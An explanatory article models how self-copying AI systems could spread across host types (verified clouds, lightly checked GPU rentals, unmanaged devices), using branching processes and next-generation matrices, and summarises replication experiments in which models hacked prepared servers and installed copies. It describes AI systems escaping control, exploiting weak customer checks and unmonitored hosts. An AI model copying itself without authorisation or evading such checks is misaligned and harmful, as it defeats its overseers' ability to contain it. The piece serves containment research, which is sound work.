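# Local niches where AI copies can spread although the average copy does not replace itself

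## Copies, host types and the growth threshold

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights, which a person with suitable hardware and some supporting software can run almost anywhere. Researchers who study loss of control over AI consider a case in which a system running without authorisation obtains another machine and installs itself there without human help, and the new instance then does the same. Nobody has documented uncontrolled spread of this kind, but researchers can still work out in advance what conditions would allow it to sustain itself. The reasoning is similar to that used in epidemiology, where an outbreak can grow if each case leads, on average, to more than one new case.

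Copies can keep multiplying on one type of host even when the copies as a whole seem to be dying out. For example, a cloud company that checks its customers might shut a copy down within a day, while a copy on a neglected server might run for months and make several more. Anyone deciding where to put containment effort needs to know whether such a type of host exists, and they cannot tell from a single average over all hosts.

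### What counts as a copy

Here, a copy is a running AI system that has the weights it needs (or access to servers that run them) and the surrounding software, and that can help set up more such systems. Duplicating the weights file alone is not enough, because the file does nothing without processors with enough memory, a program that runs the model, and a harness, the software that lets the model issue commands and see their results. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on risk evaluations, similarly defines self-replication as the deployment of a complete, functional replica, with its weights, application code and runtime environment.

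A working replica may be unable to copy itself further. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran replication tests on machines they had set up themselves, and distinguished replicas that only answer requests from those that also launch the next round of copying. Only a replica able to continue the copying counts as a copy here, and this distinction can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a system sets up two responsive replicas over its life, and only 40 per cent of such replicas can continue. An analyst who counts every responsive replica gets 2 and expects the lineage to double, but the system produces only 0.8 copies on average, so the lineage shrinks.

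Computer security has had the same condition since its early days. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that inserts a copy of itself, sometimes an altered one, into other programs. He added that each infected program can infect more, which is why the infection grows.

### One kind of host

If all hosts are alike, the standard model is a one-type branching process, in which each copy independently leaves a random number of successors, drawn from the same distribution with mean *m*. A generation is one step from a copy to the copies it directly makes, however long that takes. The expected number of copies is multiplied by *m* each generation. With *m* = 0.8, an initial 100 copies fall to an expected 80, then 64, then 51, and about 11 by the tenth generation. With *m* = 1, the expected number stays at 100. With *m* = 1.2, it rises to 120, then 144, then 173, and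 reaches 619 by the tenth generation.

Expected numbers leave out luck, which matters a great deal when the lineage is small. In a simple model, each copy leaves either two successors or none, and the chance of two is 40, 50 or 60 per cent, which gives the three means above. A lineage has died out by generation *n* + 1 if the founder left nothing, or if it left two successors and both of their lineages died out within *n* generations. If *p* is the chance of leaving two and *q*ₙ is the chance of extinction by generation *n*, then *q*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *p*) + *p* × *q*ₙ². Applying this repeatedly from *q*₀ = 0 gives the following figures for one founder.

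| Mean successors per copy | Expected copies in generation 10 | Chance of extinction by generation 10 | Chance of extinction ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 97% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 86% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 6.19 | 65% | 67% |

If each copy makes fewer than one new copy on average, the lineage is certain to die out, however much the number varies from copy to copy. Cadotte (2026), who models populations of self-copying AI agents as branching processes in *Evolutionary AI Control*, gives a short argument for this. The chance that a lineage has any members left cannot exceed its expected number of members, which goes to zero. If the mean, *m*, is 0.8, the expected number after twenty generations is 0.012, so at most 1.2 per cent of lineages survive that long. The expected number of copies over the whole life of the lineage, including the founder, is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) =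 5.

If each copy leaves one successor on average, the expected number of copies stays constant, but the lineage is still certain to die out eventually unless every copy leaves exactly one. The average holds steady because the shrinking share of lineages that survive have grown larger. After ten generations, 14 per cent of lineages survive, with about seven copies each.

When the mean is above one, growth is possible but not certain. In this lottery, two thirds of lineages with a mean of 1.2 die out, nearly all of them early. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, describe the same behaviour in their models of ordinary viruses, where the birth rate is the daily chance that an infected machine infects another and the death rate is the daily chance that somebody finds and cleans it. A virus whose birth rate exceeds its death rate may spread, but it may also die out before it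 has spread much. In their simulation of 100 machines with a birth rate five times the death rate, infections rose and then levelled off. With a birth rate 10 per cent below the death rate, there were briefly a few infections and then none.

A mean below one ensures that every lineage eventually dies out, but it does not cap the total number of copies if new ones keep arriving from outside. Cadotte works this out for an authorised population of agents that leaks unauthorised copies. In the simplest version, with a steady ten escapes per generation and *m* = 0.8, the unauthorised population settles at 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50. If the authorised population grows and leaks in proportion to its size, the unauthorised population grows with it. The arithmetic below counts only the descendants of copies that have already escaped.

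### Several kinds of host

The mean *m* depends on the host as well as the program. Brain, one of the first viruses for DOS personal computers, infected the boot sectors of diskettes but not those of hard disks. White and colleagues recount that it spread around the world while people started their computers from diskettes, then declined once most machines started from a hard disk. The program had not changed, but it had almost no opportunity to spread from the newer machines.

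The analyst must therefore sort hosts into types, each a class of places to run (a platform, a cloud, a class of device, a jurisdiction) treated as alike for copying, detection and removal. Because a copy on one type may make new copies on another, *m* has to be replaced by a number for every pair of types. These numbers form the next-generation matrix, K. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the expected number of new copies that one copy on type *j* makes on type *i* over its life.

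The calculations from here on use an example with three host types. Strict clouds are large providers that verify customers and watch for abuse. Lightly checked rentals are companies that rent out computing power and ask few questions. Unmanaged devices are machines that nobody looks after. The numbers are invented to make the effects easy to see.

| New copies on … | made by one copy on a strict cloud | made by one copy on a lightly checked rental | made by one copy on an unmanaged device |
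|---|---|---|---|
| strict clouds | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| lightly checked rentals | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| unmanaged devices | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| *column total* | *0.45* | *1.50* | *0.80* |

Each column of K gives the number of copies that one copy on a given host type is expected to make over its life, broken down by the host type they land on. A copy on a strict cloud makes an expected 0.30 copies on strict clouds, 0.10 on rentals and 0.05 on devices, or 0.45 in all. A copy on a rental makes 1.50 in all. The entries off the diagonal are the transfer rates between types. Epidemiologists read their matrices the same way. *Projecting a second wave of COVID-19 in Japan with variable interventions* uses a two-type matrix for low-risk and high-risk settings, in which each column total is the reproduction number of that group. Row totals do not have this meaning, so the layout needs checking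 in any analysis. Some writers put the parents in the rows, as Cadotte does in a table of offspring shares.

Each entry combines how long a copy lasts with how quickly it makes new copies. A value of 0.30 could mean that a copy runs for three days and makes one new copy every ten days on average, or that it runs for thirty days and makes one every hundred. Estimating these quantities from replication experiments raises separate difficulties.

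The method comes from the study of infectious disease. Textbooks had long defined the basic reproduction number, R0, as the number of new cases that a "typical" infected person causes in a population where everyone is susceptible, but it was unclear who counted as typical when people differ. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz (1990), in *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0*, resolved this by defining R0 through the long-run behaviour of the next-generation operator, of which K is the simplest form. Van den Driessche and Watmough (2002), in *Reproduction numbers and sub-threshold endemic equilibria for compartmental models of disease transmission*, showed how to build the matrix for a large family of disease models and proved that the threshold is at R0 = 1.

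*Threshold Conditions for Arbitrary Cascade Models on Arbitrary Networks* counts Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM among the earliest to apply epidemic models to computer viruses. Their first paper on the subject appeared in 1991. Of the thousands of DOS viruses known in 1995, White and colleagues had seen fewer than 10 per cent in real incidents. An earlier IBM study, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), had already attributed the rarity of most viruses partly to their falling below the epidemic threshold.

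### Multiplying by K

Release a hundred copies, all on strict clouds. The next generation is a hundred times the first column, or 30 copies on strict clouds, 10 on rentals and 5 on devices. The generation after that has parents of all three types, so each row of K now collects contributions from each:

- strict clouds: 0.30 × 30 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.10 × 5 = 11.5
- lightly checked rentals: 0.10 × 30 + 1.20 × 10 + 0.10 × 5 = 15.5
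- unmanaged devices: 0.05 × 30 + 0.10 × 10 + 0.60 × 5 = 5.5

That step multiplies a vector (the list of copies by type) by K. The total has gone from 100 to 45 to 32.5. Repeating the step gives the left half of the next table. The right half starts with the hundred copies on lightly checked rentals instead.

| Generation | Total, started on strict clouds | Growth factor | Total, started on rentals | Growth factor |
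|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| 1 | 45.0 | 0.45 | 150.0 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 0.72 | 197.0 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 32.8 | 1.01 | 249.7 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 1.16 | 312.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 46.0 | 1.21 | 389.2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 132.7 | 1.24 | 1,147.4 | 1.24 |

The two runs differ sharply at first, and the early fall in the cloud run shows how an average can mislead. By the tenth generation, both have a growth factor of about 1.24 and the same composition, with about 16 per cent of copies on strict clouds, 71 per cent on rentals and 12 per cent on devices (the figures do not sum to 100 because of rounding). The only lasting difference is that the population that began on rentals stays about 8.6 times as large as the other.

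### The spectral radius and the two eigenvectors

The Perron–Frobenius theorem, which Oskar Perron proved in 1907 for tables of positive numbers and Georg Frobenius extended in 1912, guarantees this outcome. If every entry of K is positive, repeated multiplication always leads to the same growth factor and mix of types. Where the first copies start affects only the eventual scale.

The growth factor is the spectral radius of K, written ρ, which is the largest of the matrix's eigenvalues in absolute value. An eigenvalue is a number by which the matrix scales some vector without changing its direction. In the example, the eigenvalues are about 1.24, 0.59 and 0.27. The growth factors in the table approach 1.24 because the parts of the starting vector that correspond to the two smaller eigenvalues shrink every generation.

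The mix that growth settles into is the right eigenvector, *v*, which satisfies K*v* = ρ*v*. A population already in this stable type mix keeps its proportions as its size changes. For example, with shares of 0.164, 0.712 and 0.124, the next generation on rentals is 0.10 × 0.164 + 1.20 × 0.712 + 0.10 × 0.124 = 0.883, which is 1.24 times 0.712. Diekmann and colleagues treat the typical individual as one drawn from the mix that the spread produces, regardless of where the first cases turned up. Weighting the column totals by this mix gives 0.164 × 0.45 + 0.712 × 1.50 + 0.124 × 0.80 = 1.24, which is again the spectral radius.

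The left eigenvector *w*, which satisfies *w*K = ρ*w*, accounts for the lasting difference in size. Its entries are the reproductive values of the host types, meaning how much a copy on each type contributes to later growth. If a copy on a rental has a value of 1, a copy on an unmanaged device has a value of 0.174 and one on a strict cloud 0.116. The value of a copy is the total value of the copies it directly makes, divided by ρ. For a strict cloud, that is (0.30 × 0.116 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.174)/1.24 = 0.116. A copy on a rental is therefore worth about 8.6 copies on strict clouds, which is the ratio between the two runs.

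If *x* is the starting vector and *n* is large, the population after *n* generations is close to ρⁿ × (*w*·*x* / *w*·*v*) × *v*, where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. The factor in brackets scales the starting population up or down depending on which host types the copies start on. In the long run, 100 copies starting on strict clouds are equivalent to about 15 starting in the stable mix, and 100 starting on rentals to about 133.

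If K contains zeros, the theorem needs two conditions. The types must be connected, meaning that copies on any type can reach any other, directly or through intermediate types. If copies on strict clouds could make new ones only on strict clouds, a lineage starting there would shrink to 0.30 of its size each generation and die out, however fast rentals were growing. The lineage must also not cycle rigidly between types. Diekmann and colleagues give the example of insect-borne diseases, in which people infect only insects and insects infect only people. If one person infected 8 mosquitoes and one mosquito infected half a person on average, the number of cases would alternately grow eightfold and halve. The spectral radius is then √(8 × 0.5) = 2, the correct average growth factor per generation, while the largest single-generation factor, 8, would greatly overstate the growth. Every entry of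 K in the running example is positive, so it meets both conditions.

### Reading the threshold

The one-type rule carries over with ρ in place of *m*. If ρ is below one, K is subcritical and every lineage dies out. If ρ is above one and the types are connected, K is supercritical and growth can sustain itself from any starting type, though a lineage that begins with one copy may still die out by chance. The example has a ρ of 1.24, so it is supercritical. These results assume that free hosts are plentiful and the entries of K stay fixed, and real spread would eventually make both assumptions less accurate.

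The spectral radius of K is the population's growth factor per generation, so converting it to calendar time requires the length of a generation. At 1.24, the population doubles about every 3.2 generations, which is about three weeks if a generation takes a week and over three months if it takes a month.

The size of ρ also depends on what the analyst counts as new. A system that transfers itself to another machine and shuts down on the old one has moved, leaving one copy as before. Epidemiologists have the same problem with patients who pass from one stage of an illness to another. In a tuberculosis model, van den Driessche and Watmough show that treating a failed cure as a new infection changes the spectral radius but leaves it on the same side of one. *The Failure of R0* gives an absurd example, adding an arbitrary 5 to both the rate of new infections and the rate of removal. If the true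 rates are 2 and 1, the reproduction number drops from 2 to 7/6, although the epidemic has not changed. The sizes of two ρ estimates for AI copies are therefore comparable only if both analysts distinguished moving from copying in the same way.

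## Dividing hosts into types

An analyst has to choose the host types before estimating the entries of K, and a bad choice can make a supercritical matrix look subcritical. The running example has only three types, but a real analysis starts with hundreds of companies and many kinds of device, and the analyst has to decide which to treat as alike.

### When two hosts are alike

Merging two types loses nothing if copies on both make the same average number of new copies on each type that remains after the merger. Strict clouds and lightly checked rentals don't meet this condition. If they were merged into one type, "rented machines", a copy on a strict cloud would make an average of 0.40 copies on rented machines and 0.05 on unmanaged devices, while a copy on a lightly checked rental would make 1.40 and 0.10.

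Nobody has such numbers for real hosts, so the analyst has to go by features that would make the numbers differ.

| Feature | Question about the host | Where it enters K |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment checks | Can a copy open an account and pay? | The host's row (copies arriving there) |
| Detection and removal | How long does a copy run before someone stops it? | The host's column (copies made from there) |
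| Hardware | Can it run the model, and how fast? | Both |
| Patching | Does anyone fix known security flaws? | Mostly the row |
| Legal reach | Who can order the owner to remove a copy? | Mostly the column |

A workable procedure has four steps:

1. List the places where the model could run, leaving out any without enough memory or processing power.
2. Grade each place on the five features. Coarse grades such as "strict" and "lax" are enough.
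3. Put places with the same grades into one type.
4. Split a type further only if the split could change a decision.

Each service needs its own grade, because one company may run several. Saturn Cloud, a software vendor, sorts companies that rent out graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models) into tiers. These range from clouds whose sales teams approve each customer to open marketplaces. RunPod's "Secure Cloud" is in one tier and its "Community Cloud" marketplace is in another.

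Two clouds that differ only in how hard they are to enter can share a type if the aim is just to find the spectral radius, because a copy already running on either would spread equally well, but they need separate types if someone is considering tighter checks at one of them.

### Identity and payment checks

Renting a host for one copy would cost roughly $700 to $1,400 a month for the smaller models that Air and colleagues tested, and $3,600 to $5,800 for the larger one. The smaller models need a single Nvidia A100 processor, at $1 to $2 an hour, while the larger one needs two H100s, at $5 to $8 an hour for the pair. The copy also needs a payment method that the provider accepts.

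Providers differ widely in what else they ask for. Saturn Cloud, a vendor describing its own market, says that getting H100s from Amazon's cloud often takes a support ticket explaining the intended use and then days or weeks of waiting, and that Google and Microsoft have similar processes. At many smaller GPU clouds, it says, a customer can sign up, add a payment method and start within minutes. These differences concern approval for scarce hardware, not proof of identity. An analyst should record the two separately, since a copy with a plausible business story might get approval for the hardware but fail an identity check.

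*RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, included a simple identity check that asked for a selfie and a matching identity document. Every model failed it, although models handled the websites of compute providers well and could pick machines of a suitable size. The institute expected scores to improve substantially as image generation got better, so hosts may need to be reclassified as strict or lax with each generation of models.

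A customer whom one provider refuses can also spread its use over several other providers or jurisdictions (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). For this reason, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) concludes that audits of each customer's computing would probably require cloud providers to share information. Without such sharing, a refusal lowers the entries in one row of K and may raise those in another.

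Some copies would not need to rent processors. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes an agent that buys access to a model running on a commercial provider's servers, which it can currently do under a pseudonym. The provider could notice odd patterns of use or cost, but there would be no stolen weights to look for. Companies that sell such access therefore need a separate host type. The internal systems of AI developers may need one too, because they already have the servers and software for running models. The Albanian news site Albeu reports that Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch he thinks unauthorised replication may be more likely there.

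### Rules on knowing the customer

Governments could narrow the gap between providers by requiring all of them to verify customers. In January 2024 BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, announced a proposal to make American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the department believed that many providers already collected this information and that the rule would set a baseline. The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* had recorded no further step by April 2026. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed and not enacted.

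*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says a US executive order imposed identity checks on cloud providers, but the checks depended on a Commerce Department regulation that was proposed but never finalized.

A different US rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, aims to stop companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries renting advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will give such companies more than a set amount of computing power (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The limit is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is 375 times what the larger model in Air and colleagues' tests needs.

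The rule may still lead foreign data centres to keep better records. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that exporters must obtain evidence of a data centre's customer checks, including who owns its customers. But a check for Chinese ownership might not catch a copy using an ordinary account. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain, because Congress has not passed the bill that would have clearly authorised controls on remote access, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes.

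Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. This would help the authorities locate hardware but would not identify the people renting it. An analyst should therefore grade a rental company on what it checks, rather than assume that its home country's rules make it strict.

### Who owns the compute, and where it is

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. This concentration makes it easier to cover most of the world's capacity with a few agreements, but it does not rule out a niche in the rest. One per cent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count is about 200,000, and a copy might need only one or two.

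Much of the remainder is hard to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the chips to particular companies. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more. A site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive cooling equipment outside. Their analysis also excludes consumer GPUs, so more small sites can run a copy than these figures suggest.

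A chip's ownership is a poor guide to which courts and regulators have power over it. Epoch AI assigns chips to the company that owns them, but that company may have built its data centres in another country. Epoch AI's figure for China also leaves out smuggled chips. According to *Who Owns the Future?* by Visuals for Humans, a secondary source that draws on Epoch AI, about 75 per cent of AI compute is located in the United States and 15 per cent in China. These shares are good enough for a first division by jurisdiction, but working out which court or regulator could have a particular machine switched off requires knowing where that machine is.

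Even the customer renting a GPU may not know which chip it is or where it is located, because they see only the model name, region and price that the provider reports. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) considers providers or resellers that substitute a different chip or misstate its location. It proposes identifying a rented chip by small differences in its internal timing, and reports a test on five GPUs. Until such checks are common, some hosts will be assigned to the wrong type because their labels are false.

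### Consumer devices

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report experiments at the AI company Anthropic on running small models on cheap hardware. A model with nine billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. These included small hobbyist boards, Macs and gaming GPUs, according to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. Chip design is therefore a weaker basis for dividing devices into types than memory, speed or maintenance.

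The researchers also linked 15 Android television boxes, costing about $55 each, and ran a model of about 25 billion parameters across them. Here the host is the whole group of boxes, which cost about $825. Counting each box as a host would overstate the number of copies fifteenfold. How long such a copy lasts depends partly on whether it can replace a box that someone unplugs.

Many of these devices are easy to break into. The Kimwolf botnet, a remotely controlled network of hijacked machines, included more than 1.8 million Android devices, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. If all of them were as capable as the boxes in the experiment, they would make 120,000 groups of fifteen. But people ran Kimwolf, and there is less evidence that an AI system could do the same unaided. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*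 reports that Anthropic's test network was an emulation with a trivial security flaw. Michael Bailey, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, told Engadget that AI could automate adapting malware to new devices, but that Anthropic had not demonstrated this convincingly.

Hosts also differ in how copies can be removed from them. A cloud company can stop its own machines, but Zhou and Freeman note that copies spread over household devices would have no central point where someone could shut them off. They expect such copies to multiply slowly, doubling over days. A company laptop protected by a security team may have the same processor as a neglected home computer, but it is a different type of host.

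### How merging hides a niche

Suppose investigators know of 100 copies, 95 on strict clouds and 5 on lightly checked rentals, and an analyst merges the two types. The analyst would naturally fill in the merged column by averaging the two original columns, weighted by these counts. The average copy on a rented machine then makes 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 1.40 = 0.45 copies on rented machines and 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0525 on unmanaged devices. A copy on an unmanaged device makes 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 copies on rented machines and still makes 0.60 on unmanaged devices.

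| New copies on … | made by one copy on a rented machine | made by one copy on an unmanaged device |
|---|---|---|
| rented machines | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| unmanaged devices | 0.0525 | 0.60 |

The spectral radius of this matrix is about 0.65, so the analyst would expect every lineage to die out. The three-type matrix has a spectral radius of 1.24. The two matrices give the same total after one generation but different totals after that.

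| Generation | Total copies, three types | Total copies, merged types |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50.3 | 50.3 |
| 2 | 40.7 | 26.8 |
| 3 | 43.7 | 15.1 |
| 4 | 51.7 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 63.1 | 5.4 |

The error comes from holding the 95-to-5 split fixed. Copies on strict clouds mostly disappear while those on rentals multiply, so by the fifth generation rentals hold 81 per cent of the copies on rented machines. Averaging the columns with the long-run mix, about 19 to 81, would give a merged matrix with the correct spectral radius of 1.24, but the analyst must solve the unmerged matrix to find that mix. The merged matrix looks subcritical with any share of rentals below 56 per cent.

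Early data are especially likely to cause this mistake if most copies start on the large clouds.

### Too many types

Giving every host its own type is impractical because a matrix with *n* types has *n*² entries, so three types need 9 entries and ten types need 100. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025), who rate GPU clouds for the research firm SemiAnalysis, tracked 209 providers. Giving each provider its own type would require 43,681 entries, and nearly all of them would have no data.

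Small samples can also make niches appear where none exist. Suppose that every copy makes 0.8 new copies on average, whatever its host, and that copies never change type. An analyst observes 60 copies, split evenly among the types, and calculates the average for each type. If the number of new copies each one makes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, at least one type's average will often exceed 1 by chance.

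| Number of types | Copies observed on each | Chance that at least one type looks supercritical |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 4% |
| 3 | 20 | 35% |
| 10 | 6 | 90% |

With ten types, the analyst would almost certainly report a niche and might send investigators to a harmless platform. Picking the worst type after seeing the data makes this more likely, so the analyst should use the five features to define the types before looking at how copies fared on each type.

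### When to stop splitting

Splitting a host type further is worthwhile if it could change a decision. The analyst can check this by trying the most extreme split that is plausible given the known differences between hosts, recalculating the spectral radius, and seeing whether the preferred action changes.

Suppose that copies in the example last twice as long on half of the strict clouds as on the other half. The longer-lived copies then make a third more new copies than the present average, and the others make a third fewer. If copies on each half never spread to the other, and arrivals from elsewhere divide evenly, the spectral radius is still 1.24, and the case for acting on rentals does not change. Strict clouds could contain a niche of their own only if copies on some of them made more than three times as many new copies as the average, because that average is now 0.30. Without some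 reason to expect so large a difference, the analyst can keep strict clouds as one type.

It is less clear whether to split unmanaged devices. Suppose a planned measure would halve the rentals' own entry, from 1.20 to 0.60. With three types, the calculated spectral radius falls to about 0.75, below the threshold of 1 for sustained spread. But the devices' own entry of 0.60 is an average. A tenth of the copies on devices might be on powerful, neglected home computers and make an average of 1.30 more copies each on machines of the same kind, while the rest make 0.52. The overall average would still be 0.60, but the spectral radius would be at least 1.30, because it can never be lower than a diagonal entry. The measure against rentals would then fail to stop the spread, so the analysis should include this split even if the analyst can supply only a range of values for the new entries.

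## Estimating how many new copies each copy makes

Nobody has counted how many new copies each copy makes in the field, so an analyst has to estimate each entry of K from its components. Laboratory experiments have measured some of these, but others are still guesses, especially how long a copy would last on a real host.

### Breaking an entry into factors

The expected number of new copies that one copy on type *j* makes on type *i* is a product of three factors:

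- **Attempts:** how many times over its life the copy tries to set up a new copy on type *i*.
- **Chance of success:** how likely an attempt is to produce a working replica.
- **Chance of lasting:** how likely that replica is to run long enough to begin copying.

The number of times a copy tries to replicate depends mostly on its host, since a copy that runs longer or on faster hardware can try more often, and partly on which targets it chooses. The chance that an attempt succeeds and the chance that the new copy lasts depend mostly on the target, including its identity checks.

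In the running example, a copy on a lightly checked rental makes 1.20 new copies on rentals. The middle column below shows invented factors that give this value, and the outer columns show values an analyst might be unable to rule out.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Chance of success | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Chance of lasting | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| *Entry of K (product)* | *0.18* | *1.20* | *5.76* |
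| *Spectral radius of K, other entries unchanged* | *0.65* | *1.24* | *5.77* |

The low and high columns assume that all three guesses are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the analyst can combine them by taking the logarithm of the ratio between each factor's low (or high) value and its middle value, squaring the results, adding them and taking the square root. The entry then ranges from about 0.40 to 3.0, and the spectral radius from 0.68 to 3.01. But the errors may be linked. If a rental company monitors its machines better than the analyst assumed, copies there will make fewer attempts and new replicas will be less likely to last.

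An error in a single factor can reverse the conclusion. For example, lowering only the chance of lasting to 0.30 reduces the spectral radius to 0.82, which is below 1.

An analyst can also easily count early removals twice. Suppose providers shut down half of all new replicas before they act, and the rest make six attempts each. The average over all replicas is three attempts. Multiplying 3 × 0.40 × 0.50 gives 0.60 instead of the correct 1.20, because the average of three already includes the replicas that made no attempts. The analyst should average attempts only over replicas that lasted, since only those count as copies.

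### How often attempts succeed

Early tests covered only part of the process. Researchers at Fudan University told two open-weight models to copy themselves, and one succeeded in five of ten trials and the other in nine, according to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*. The critique *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* notes that the replicas ran on a separate filesystem, and it also identifies statistical gaps. Nine successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate from about 60 to 98 per cent.

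In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, which divides replication into 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing a replica and keeping it running. They concluded that the models of the time were not a credible threat but were improving quickly. UK AISI reported that models struggled to install replicas and maintain access, and cautioned that a model that passed every task might still fail at the whole sequence.

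RepliBench scores also need converting before they can be used to estimate K, because a task counts as passed if any of ten tries works. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but if tries are independent, a 50 per cent score requires a success rate of only 6.7 per cent per try. The institute's measure of replication ability rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, according to Air and colleagues.

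Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence in May 2026. In each run, an agent had to take over a prepared server, install a model and its software there, and get the new model to answer requests.

| Model making the attempt | Successes / runs without a refusal | Success rate | Success rate counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 / 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 / 25 | 0% | 0% |
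| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 / 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 / 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 / 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 / 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 / 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0 / 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 / 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 / 36 | 33% | 15% |

Long-run growth depends on the success rate of Qwen3.5-122B, not the 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, because the Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights and installed Qwen instead. Ten attempts by Opus would leave about eight Qwen replicas, but each of those would leave only about two from ten attempts of its own.

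Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19 per cent of runs against the first target to 9 per cent (10 of 114) in the second step and 6 per cent (6 of 94) in the third. Each step used targets with different weaknesses, so the decline may come from the targets rather than from the replicas getting worse. When the replication process also had to launch the next attempt itself, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs.

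The researchers also started Qwen3.6-27B once on a machine in Canada, and it copied itself in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped the experiment. At the 33 per cent success rate measured for this model, about 4 per cent of such chains would complete three steps. This single run shows that such a chain is possible but is weak evidence of how often one would succeed.

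Palisade Research, where Air and colleagues did this work, also published a simulator in which a capable model produces about 13,000 replicas in 12 hours. The number of replicas doubles every 53 minutes, about as long as one step took in the chain across four countries. The simulation assumes unlimited vulnerable targets and no defence, and Palisade calls the result an upper limit.

### Spread through a network

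Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, measured spread through a whole network. They built a worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) driven by an open-weight model small enough to run on one GPU, and released it into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. Over 15 seven-day runs, it installed itself on an average of 20.4 machines and reached an average of 5.1 generations. In a run they present as representative, it reached 27 machines in five generations.

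The 15 runs contained 954 attempts. The worm identified the planted weakness in 785 of them, gained full control in 346 and started a working replica in 306, or 32 per cent. Most failures came before the worm had control of the machine, whereas Qwen3.5-122B in Palisade's tests often took control and then failed to install the replica. The worm had purpose-built installation tools, so the software around the model may explain part of the difference. Combining success rates for different stages from different experiments could therefore give a misleading estimate.

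In any finished family tree, the average number of successors per member is below one, however fast the tree grew, because every member except the founder has exactly one parent. The runs averaged about 64 attempts and 21.4 agents, counting the founder, so each agent made about three attempts and left 20.4/21.4, or 0.95, successors. That figure therefore doesn't show that the spread was subcritical. To estimate K, the analyst needs copies that started early, while targets were plentiful, and that had time to leave successors.

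Most replicas also depended on processors elsewhere. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have GPUs, and in the main runs the researchers ran the model on a shared pool of processors. In a separate test, they gave the agent control of the target machine, and it installed the model in 22 of 32 attempts. If this rate carries over to the main runs, about 25 per cent of attempts on suitable machines would produce a replica with its own working model.

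### Undefended targets and visible transfers

All these targets were easier than many real ones. Air and colleagues gave each server one simple weakness and told the agent which server to attack. Guan and colleagues put at least one weakness on every machine and ran no antivirus software or active firewall. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, objected that Palisade's test environments were poorly defended and that ordinary monitoring would make a difference. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports the objection that moving hundreds of gigabytes would be conspicuous on a monitored network.

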